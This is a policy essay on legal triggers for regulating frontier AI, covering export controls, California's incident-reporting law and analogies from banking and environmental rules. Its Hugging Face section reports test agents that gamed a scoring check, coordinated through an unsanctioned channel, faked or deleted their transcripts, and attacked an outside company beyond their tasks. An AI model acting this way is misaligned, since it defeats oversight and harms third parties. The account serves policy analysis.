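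The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

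The letter cited fears that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A demonstration that someone could bypass Fable's safeguards prompted the letter, and the two sides disagreed about how serious that was. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the method could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

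The department lifted the order in two stages. On 26 June, a second letter removed Mythos 5's license requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the department's statement that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, the German broadcaster, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. No court had ruled on the order by then, and officials had not published a test that the models had to pass.

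### Whether access is an export

The order's weakest legal point was its assumption that using a model is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, design or code. In 2016 the bureau said that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. It had also long held that renting out computing power is not an export, and it took the same view of software that foreigners used remotely.

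The department could reply that access amounts to release because it allows distillation. The essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation may be much more practical than reverse engineering, so the comparison is imperfect. But a company can limit distillation by capping how many questions a customer asks, without cutting off every foreign user.

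Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, that some answers, such as working attack code, might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. This would support a duty to block those answers. It would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block them.

The grounds cited in the letter are also narrower than its scope. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the order covered a Canadian accountant as well as a Chinese intelligence officer. An American company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. Even members of Congress who wanted to control remote access seem to have doubted that current law allowed it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to grant that power, though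 legislatures sometimes pass such bills merely to remove doubt.

The department has since taken a legally safer approach to chips. Its November 2026 rule on data centers depends on what the chip supplier knows, and the rule does not declare remote use an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's older position without entirely reversing it.

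### The secret pre-release framework

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to frontier models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a group led by the National Security Agency and access for up to 30 days before release. A classified benchmark and classified thresholds determine which models are "covered frontier models", according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

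Critics argue that the June letter made the framework compulsory in practice. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had requested this. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused a request. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do.

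The argument is convincing as a description of how companies are likely to behave. A developer that asks permission because it fears an order is in much the same position as one that needs a license. It is worse off in one respect, because a licensing statute would normally specify what to submit, how long the decision could take and how to appeal.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The good reasons for keeping the test questions secret do not justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the procedure for reviewing one. A start-up cannot tell whether a classified threshold applies to it,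 so the framework does little to trigger action by developers the government has not contacted.

### Speed and due process

The due-process objection is that a company can lose its main product without knowing the standard, seeing the evidence or having a chance to answer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June order "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government was already in court with Anthropic over a separate Pentagon dispute, so outsiders could not easily tell whether officials were acting out of fear of the model or dislike of the company.

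Export control law gives companies few of the usual protections against agency decisions. The 2018 act lets the bureau issue rules without first publishing a proposal and taking comments. It also exempts the bureau's decisions from the statute normally used to challenge agencies in court, so a company generally has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Under the same act, the bureau's rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely". The bureau quoted those words in January 2025 when it gave companies four months to prepare for the control on model weights.

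The government sometimes has to act quickly. If Sacks was right about the cyberweapon, a month's notice would have given foreign intelligence services a month to use it. Conner himself accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Mayer Brown finds that what is publicly known about the models' hacking abilities provides some factual basis for the concern about military intelligence. But while urgency justifies acting before a hearing, it does not explain why the government published no reasons once the models were offline.

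The proposed safeguards mostly apply after the order takes effect, so they need not slow it down.

- **Disclosure and review.** Conner wants Congress to require public disclosure of any order restricting a model, guarantee access to the courts, and perhaps let Congress override the order.
- **A deadline for the government.** ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would let an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless officials went to court.
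- **Published technical criteria.** Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could use a temporary category on its control list to tell every developer which technical features concern it.
- **Outside assessment.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model that a third party finds unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism.
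- **Protection for speech.** Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

Another useful safeguard would be to require officials to run the same demonstration on other leading models, before the order or within a few days of it, and record the result. If GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, as Anthropic said, the government would have to restrict both models or explain why it treated them differently. The comparison would take little time and make it harder to single out a company for other reasons.

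Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government had no standard process for evaluating a security risk and no proportionate remedy to order once it found one. A catch-all makes this worse because its only tool is a license requirement. Officials can attach conditions to a license, but an order that takes effect in 90 minutes leaves no time to negotiate them.

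### Unknown exporters and slow change

In principle, a catch-all does better on the unknown-developer test than any trigger that depends on size, because it applies even to a five-person start-up or a model that took almost no compute. But it still depends on what developers and officials know. The knowledge duty works only if the developer learns what its customer intends, and an honest developer may never find out. The letter doesn't work at all for an unknown developer, because officials have to know who the developer is before they can send it.

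The duty also applies only to exports, so it does not cover an American who misuses an American model at home. The regulations generally exclude software that is already public, which limits their effect on open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The November rule on chips is one attempt at this, since even a downloaded model needs hardware to run on.

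The two routes handle gradual onset differently. Officials can send a letter at any time, without waiting for a measurement to cross a threshold, so they can restrict a model that becomes dangerous through better software or longer inference as easily as a new one. The knowledge duty can also cover gradual changes in use. Under the November rule, a data center that starts with harmless customers and slowly sells more computing to Chinese companies can need a license when it passes the limit, even though nobody exports a new chip.

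But officials don't have to send a letter as risk rises. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. The department used its export powers only in June, after Fable had reached the public and another company had shown a way around its safeguards. Officials who may use a power at any time tend to wait until an event makes them use it, so a catch-all fails the gradual-onset test unless the law also requires them to review the evidence at regular intervals.

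## Incidents and imminent harm as triggers

Some legal duties begin only after an accident. A driver must report a crash that injures someone, and in many places a company that loses customers' personal data must tell them. Legislators can write such duties without predicting what will cause the harm, and the duties require little until something goes wrong. AI laws and bills can require developers to report incidents, and can allow an authority to step in when harm seems imminent.

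### Critical safety incidents in California

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text that AGORA reproduces lists four kinds of event that qualify.

| Event | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results |
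| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | This causes death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

All but the last require that someone has already been harmed. For a catastrophic risk, the act's definition implies more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Earlier versions of the bill were broader. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one of the changes made for opponents narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm.

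If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, so it is of limited use as an early warning. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and gets into a hospital's network. The developer has no duty to report it until someone is hurt, unless the agent also deceived the developer in the way the last row describes. A threat to property alone, however large, doesn't shorten the deadline to 24 hours.

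The reports are confidential, though the office must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in January 2027. Members of the public can also file reports through a portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the outside was a service that fetched software packages.

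Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on METR's behalf, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is the fullest account of what the agents did. On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through a given flaw and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but the stuck ones noticed that the package service stored other agents' files, and they started leaving each other messages there. About 1,200 agents used this message board over the next few days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

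Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task. But they believed that the automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had apparently not built that check, but hundreds of agents kept trying to defeat it. On 11 July about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI first described the attack as an attempt to get the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that it was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

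The agents had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package service, moving from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network. The California Assembly's background paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents used stolen credentials, among other methods, to enter Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and published an account on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its own role on 21 July. A congressional letter from the office of Rep. Casar noted that the intrusion had apparently begun several days before OpenAI knew of it.

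### Why the state received no report

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The reason could be the size of the models, the level of harm or the wording of the definition.

The obstacle was probably the type of incident, not the size of the models. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the act was not meant to cover every security breach that involves an AI company. Outsiders still cannot be certain that the models passed 10^26 operations, because OpenAI keeps its training compute secret.

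The attack clearly did not meet the harm threshold. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion. If the loss-of-control provision had left out the words "causing death or bodily injury", it would almost certainly have covered the attack.

Whether the deception provision applies is a closer question, because it requires no injury. The act exempts only an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on assigned software. KQED reads the exemption more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers examined contained successful fakes, in which an agent seemed to run one command while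 running another.

OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than its staff, and that the faking was small in scale and did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A court might accept that. Snow testified 16 days before METR published these findings, and the California Assembly paper for the same hearing described the reporting duty as covering death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The paper did not mention deception, and the deception provision, the only one that might have applied, seems to have received little attention.

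State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack, and he is probably right. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours if a covered model acted on its own rather than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI might have disputed that the risk had "demonstrably" increased, but a report could have been due even if nobody was hurt.

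Even a broader definition would not have helped much, because SB 53 allows 15 days to report. If OpenAI had discovered the attack on the day Hugging Face published its account, the report would have been due on 31 July, ten days after OpenAI voluntarily told the public.

### California's order and report

Without a report, officials had to ask for information. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) describes a demand from 15 states, and California's attorney general announced an investigation. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called for amendments to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

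In September Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Through the order, he convened a group of experts, including Gillian Hadfield, to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He also asked how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm, and told agencies to speed up two newly signed laws on independent verification and AI auditors.

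The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations. The state would expand incident reporting and require companies to have verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. The report also proposes baseline standards, independent testing at every stage of development, and a power to cap AI self-improvement. The legislature has not yet acted on these proposals, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January.

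A shutdown power would have done little in July, because Hugging Face had stopped the attack before the state could have known whom to order. The power is useful only if reports arrive within hours, while the danger continues, and the developer is able to comply. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required them only to disclose whether they had that ability, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted version does not require that disclosure.

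Drafters also need to decide what an order can stop. One of the models in the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market, so shutting it down would have cut off paying customers who had nothing to do with the test. An official should be able to halt a particular test or use without stopping the model's other uses.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026, and whose 10^25 line drew industry criticism, contains a much narrower emergency power. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model's release or use only if all of the following were true:

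- the risk is foreseeable and imminent
- it involves more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control

To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Independent evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours.

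Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

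The evaluators also drew criticism because they could certify themselves and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Hashim did credit the draft with good provisions on company security and ways to handle containment failures, which FRONTIER dealt with less well.

Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. There was no public sign of a revised text by early December.

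Anthropic had reason to want a court involved, since in June the department had given it 90 minutes to cut off foreign users of two models. A judge and a written case are reasonable requirements for a long-lasting ban. The draft's weakness is that it also requires harm to be imminent, so the department cannot go to court until disaster is close, and by then it may not have time for a hearing. The agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July and the intrusion was over by 13 July, but an evaluator that spotted the attack at the start would have had until 14 July to report it.

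A risk can also be serious for a long time without ever being imminent. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each month of enabling a $20 billion cyberattack. In any given month, the department would struggle to show that an attack was imminent. Over two years, the chance of at least one such attack is about 21 per cent.

### "Imminent" in waste law

"Imminent" has a much broader meaning in American waste law. Under section 7003 of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue an order or sue when waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment, even if the waste is not on any list. It can act against anyone who has contributed to the danger, including past owners and transporters.

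The original 1976 text of this trigger covered waste that "is presenting" such a danger, and Congress changed this to "may present" in 1980. Courts have since held that the threat must exist now but that the harm can come years later. If a chemical is leaking toward a drinking-water well, the agency can order a clean-up before anyone drinks the contaminated water.

A law triggered by imminent harm may not apply once the danger has passed. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the owner of a restaurant site had removed contaminated soil and later sued the previous owners for the cost. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the waste no longer posed a danger when the suit began.

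A similar reading would let a regulator act on the model with a 1 per cent monthly risk. But nobody can estimate the chance that a model will enable an attack as reliably as an engineer can use groundwater samples to estimate when the chemical will reach the well. Without good evidence, a "may present" test leaves a lot to an official's opinion, which was the complaint about the June order. The test therefore suits temporary measures, with published reasons and quick court review, better than a permanent ban.

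### Mandatory steps as a bank's capital falls

Bank law takes some of the decision away from officials. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, a series of increasingly strict steps that regulators must take as a bank's capital falls. Several ratios can trigger these steps, and the simplest ones work as follows.

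| Capital as a share of assets | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Below 4 per cent | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, and faces limits on growth |
| Below 3 per cent | The regulator must also take stronger measures, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
| 2 per cent or less, counting only tangible equity | The regulator normally appoints a receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless it documents why another course would be better |

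Tangible equity is roughly what would be left for shareholders after the bank paid its debts, not counting assets such as goodwill that it could not easily sell.

The steps take effect promptly only if the reported figures are up to date. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in assets and $500 million in tangible equity, a ratio of 5 per cent. Its loans lose $310 million in value, but its managers put off recording the loss, so the reported ratio stays at 5 per cent and triggers no action. When they finally record it, the ratio drops to just under 2 per cent, and the bank crosses the thresholds for the earlier steps in a single day.

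The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that this was a general problem. Trouble with a bank's loans, earnings or management usually appeared before its capital fell. Since 2008, every bank that had gone through the process because of low capital and then failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of assets, those losses were comparable to losses from failed banks that had not gone through it. The office recommended that regulators consider adding triggers that would require earlier action.

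Silicon Valley Bank failed without ever reaching the first step. At the end of 2022, ten weeks before it failed, it had about $15 billion in unrecorded losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, against equity of about $16 billion. It still counted as well capitalised under the rules.

Mandatory steps would prevent officials from continually waiting for a better moment to act, which is one problem with discretionary AI powers. But if the first step were triggered only by a death or $1 billion in damage, it would come as late as steps triggered by bank capital, and probably later.

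### Near misses

The attack on Hugging Face was a near miss by SB 53's scale of harm, and near misses are usually much more common than disasters. If one escape in 200 ends in catastrophe, a state that is told only about catastrophes will, on average, be unaware of 199 escapes before it learns of the first catastrophe.

Aviation rules avoid this by listing events instead of harms. An American aircraft operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if everyone lands safely. An AI law could similarly require a report whenever a model does one of the following without permission:

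- reaches a network that its developer had closed to it
- enters another organisation's computers
- communicates with other agents through a channel its developer did not provide
- falsifies or deletes a log

The agents did all of these in July, at least on a small scale. A developer could usually confirm such acts from its records without deciding whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

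The caseload need not be large. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru, who works on Anthropic's cyber policy, described the review at the August hearing (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). A duty to report every unapproved message between agents could produce far more cases. A single message board could lead to 1,200 reports, so the law should count events with a common cause as one incident.

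Anthropic's review also shows a limit of SB 53's deadline, which starts when a developer discovers an incident. The company found its three cases only because another company's trouble prompted it to check. Meta has since disclosed incidents of its own, and Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, according to Mission Local. Requiring developers to review their logs at fixed intervals would uncover some of these incidents sooner.

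Developers object that reports invite lawsuits and that companies expecting punishment will stop looking for problems or stop inviting outsiders in. Concern about losing outside access influenced some of Wijk and colleagues' decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Aviation has a partial answer in a confidential system, run by NASA, through which pilots report their own mistakes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty if there was no accident or crime. An AI law could protect prompt reports in the same way and keep its heavier penalties for concealment.

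A near miss like the one in July should trigger a right of investigation as well as a report. SB 53 requires the report to give the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues argue that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples, according to The Decoder. In the July case, OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation and excluded its own response, its planned fixes and earlier incidents during training, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local.

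### Reach and timing

An incident can expose a developer that no authority has identified, because the victim may notice it first. Hugging Face found the intruders before OpenAI recognised them as its own. In principle, an incident could expose the developer of a small distilled model as well as a frontier one, but SB 53's reporting duty binds only frontier developers. A law could require victims to report attacks that appear to come from AI agents, and a power like the one in waste law could then apply to whoever was responsible. Someone would still have to trace the attack, which is hard if the developer stays silent. Incident triggers therefore pass the unknown-developer test only partly, and after the event.

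Triggers that require serious harm fail the gradual-onset test because a danger can grow for years before it injures anyone. A strict imminence requirement does little better because it leaves almost no time for the remedy. Near-miss reporting can pass the test when a danger produces visible failures as it grows, such as agents escaping from tests more often or getting further each time. It does not help when a model slowly becomes better at explaining how to make a biological weapon, because the improvement may cause no incident until someone uses it.

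## Triggers for gradual change

When models improve in small steps, each step may be smaller than the test's margin of error. A model will still cross a fixed threshold eventually, but it will look almost the same as the one before it, so the developer can reasonably ask why an expensive duty should start now. Officials will be tempted to treat the result as noise and wait for another test.

People's sense of what is normal also shifts. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation in his field took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the baseline, so they largely missed declines that spanned several generations. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is relative, so its baseline moves as well.

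### An alarm that adds up small changes

Factories have a method for noticing slow drift, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. An inspector keeps a running sum, S, and updates it after every reading:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is how far the new reading is above its normal level, in standard deviations (the usual size of the random scatter). The allowance k stops ordinary scatter from building up. The alarm sounds when S reaches a limit, h. With k = 0.25, readings of 0.6, −0.1, 0.9 and 0.7 take S to 0.35, 0, 0.65 and 1.10, so the sum is rising even though none of the readings is remarkable.

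If the true level rises by half a standard deviation and stays there, each reading adds 0.25 to S on average, so S takes about 16 readings to reach a limit of 4. That is four years with quarterly readings and 16 months with monthly ones. Random scatter shortens the average wait to about 13 readings, because S cannot fall below zero.

A lower limit gives a faster alarm but more false ones. The standard approximation gives these averages for k = 0.25:

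| Limit h | Readings needed to detect the change | If quarterly | If monthly | Readings between false alarms when nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.6 years | 6 months | 18 |
| 4 | 13 | 3.3 years | 13 months | 77 |
| 8 | 29 | 7.2 years | 29 months | 740 |

Taking readings more often helps more than choosing the limit carefully. Monthly readings with a limit of 8 detect the change in 29 months and give a false alarm about once in 60 years. Quarterly readings with a limit of 4 take 40 months and give a false alarm every 19 years. Monthly readings have this advantage only if each one provides new evidence, rather than repeating last month's test on a nearly identical model.

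The running sum also catches the change sooner than a line applied to each reading alone. A line set to give one false alarm in 77 readings takes about 24 readings to catch the same change, compared with 13 for the running sum. At one false alarm in 740 readings, the line takes about 160, compared with 29.

But the method fails if the baseline moves. Suppose the true level rises by 0.05 standard deviations every quarter, and the inspector compares each reading with the average of the previous four. The gap is always about 0.125, which is less than the allowance, so S keeps falling back to zero and the alarm sounds only by chance. After ten years the level is two standard deviations above where it started. With the original baseline, S would have reached 4 in about the 18th quarter.

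AI regulators would have trouble meeting this method's conditions. The method requires repeating the same test many times, but benchmarks often become saturated within a year or two. It also assumes a stable normal level, which AI capabilities have never had. It would suit some other quantities better, such as how often agents escape their test environments.

### A capital buffer that rises with credit

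Bank regulators created a trigger for gradual change after the 2008 crisis. Banking crises often follow years in which lending grows much faster than the economy, although no single year's lending looks reckless. The countercyclical capital buffer, which the Basel Committee introduced in 2010, requires banks to hold more capital as a boom builds and lets them use it when the boom ends.

The guide to the buffer starts with a country's total private credit as a percentage of its GDP. A statistical filter estimates the long-run trend of this ratio, using only the data available at the time. The gap is the ratio minus the trend, in percentage points. Below a gap of 2 there is no buffer, and at 10 or above the buffer is 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets. In between,

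buffer = 2.5 per cent × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

If credit is 160 per cent of GDP and the trend is 154, the gap is 6 and the buffer is 1.25 per cent.

| Gap | Buffer | For a bank with $600 billion in risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.625 per cent | $3.75 billion |
| 6 | 1.25 per cent | $7.5 billion |
| 8 | 1.875 per cent | $11.25 billion |
| 10 or more | 2.5 per cent | $15 billion |

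A bank that falls short can keep operating, but it faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. Authorities announce an increase up to 12 months before it takes effect, while a cut applies at once. Because of that notice period, the committee set the starting point at 2 so that the gap would pass it at least two to three years before a crisis, giving banks time to raise the money.

The trend is the least reliable part of the credit-to-GDP gap. In *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (2011), Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl compared the gaps that American officials would have calculated at the time with those calculated for the same dates from later data. The revisions were as large as the gaps. The main cause was that nobody can estimate a trend well at its most recent point, because its direction depends partly on what happens next. Corrections to the credit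 and GDP figures caused little of the revision.

In the example above, suppose credit keeps growing for three more years. Economists might then revise the first year's trend from 154 to 158, which shrinks that year's gap to 2 and means the buffer should have been zero. If credit collapses instead, they might revise the trend to 150, which makes the gap 10 and the buffer 2.5 per cent. Officials had to set the buffer in the first year, when the correct level could have been anywhere from zero to 2.5 per cent.

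Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, defended the gap in *The Credit-to-GDP Gap and Countercyclical Capital Buffers* (2014). They replied that officials never have future data, so the gap should be judged by whether it gave warning of crises as calculated at the time. Across many countries it did, and better than most other single indicators. This answers the statistical complaint well, since a trigger needs to predict trouble, not match a later estimate of the trend. It is less reassuring for a single country's regulator, who has to act on one gap that may be misleading.

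The committee never made the formula binding. Authorities must calculate and publish the gap, but they can set a different buffer if they explain why. They kept this discretion partly because of the measurement problem. A long boom also raises the trend, which makes later gaps smaller. After 2008 the British trend still reflected years of heavy borrowing, so the gap stayed far below zero and the formula would have produced a buffer of zero even if dangerous lending had resumed.

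Discretion made it easy for authorities to leave the buffer at zero, and by 2025 the Federal Reserve had never raised its own. When the pandemic, a shock unrelated to credit, struck in 2020, countries with a zero buffer had nothing to release. Many authorities have since decided to hold a positive buffer in normal times, an option the Basel Committee endorsed in 2022. The Bank of England aims for 2 per cent when risks are neither high nor low. These authorities have partly given up on detecting a boom early enough, so they keep some protection in place before any signal appears.

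### Triggers agreed in advance for land and water

Environmental agencies face similar uncertainty about how a forest or a fish population will respond to their decisions. Since the 1970s many have practised adaptive management, in which an agency acts, monitors the result and adjusts. Critics complained that agencies used the promise to adjust later to avoid hard decisions. In *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2012), Martin Nie and Courtney Schultz proposed triggers as a remedy, with the agency committing in advance to what it will do if monitoring shows a stated result.

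The commitment has to include an action. In 2005 US wildlife officials approved water pumping in California's Sacramento–San Joaquin delta, partly because of a plan to protect the delta smelt, a small threatened fish. The plan had numerical triggers, but when one was reached, a working group only had to meet and consider recommendations. Nobody had to reduce the pumping. In 2007 a federal court rejected the approval, finding that the plan didn't make protective action reasonably certain.

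Even good monitoring can fail if no one has committed to act on it. Researchers on Australia's Christmas Island recorded the decline of a small bat, the Christmas Island pipistrelle, from the 1990s. *Acting Fast Helps Avoid Extinction* (Martin et al., 2012) describes how the government approved a captive breeding attempt in July 2009, but by then the team could find only one bat, which disappeared that August.

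Automatic triggers have a better record. Under guidelines from 2007, Arizona and Nevada take less water from the Colorado River as Lake Mead falls. Together they lose 333,000 acre-feet a year at 1,075 feet, 417,000 below 1,050 and 500,000 below 1,025. In August 2021 federal forecasters projected that the lake would start the next year below 1,075 feet, and the government declared the first shortage that month. The states had little left to dispute because they had agreed to the cuts 14 years earlier. But the cuts were too small. In June 2022 the government asked the river's users to save another 2 to 4 million acre-feet a year, several times the largest cut in the 2007 guidelines.

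Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues took planning further in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would stop achieving its goal. They then map which measures could follow it, and choose early steps that leave later ones open. The signal to switch has to come well before the current measure fails:

trigger level = failure level − rate of rise × (time to notice + time to act)

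The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, applies this approach to London's flood defences. The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences. The main pathway assumes about 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100, and others cover up to 2.7 metres. In 2023 the agency moved the deadline for choosing a long-term option, which may be a new barrier, from 2050 to 2040. The option should be ready by 2070.

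That leaves 30 years between decision and completion. If the sea rises by 4 millimetres a year, the decision has to be made while the sea is still at least 12 centimetres below the failure level. At 8 millimetres a year, the margin has to be at least 24 centimetres, so a trigger set at 12 centimetres would come too late.

### How much AI research AI is doing

The gradual change in AI that worries lawmakers most is AI systems taking over AI research. If models help to build better models, which then help more, progress could become too fast for people to supervise. This would be hard to notice as it happens, because each step looks like the adoption of an ordinary productivity tool.

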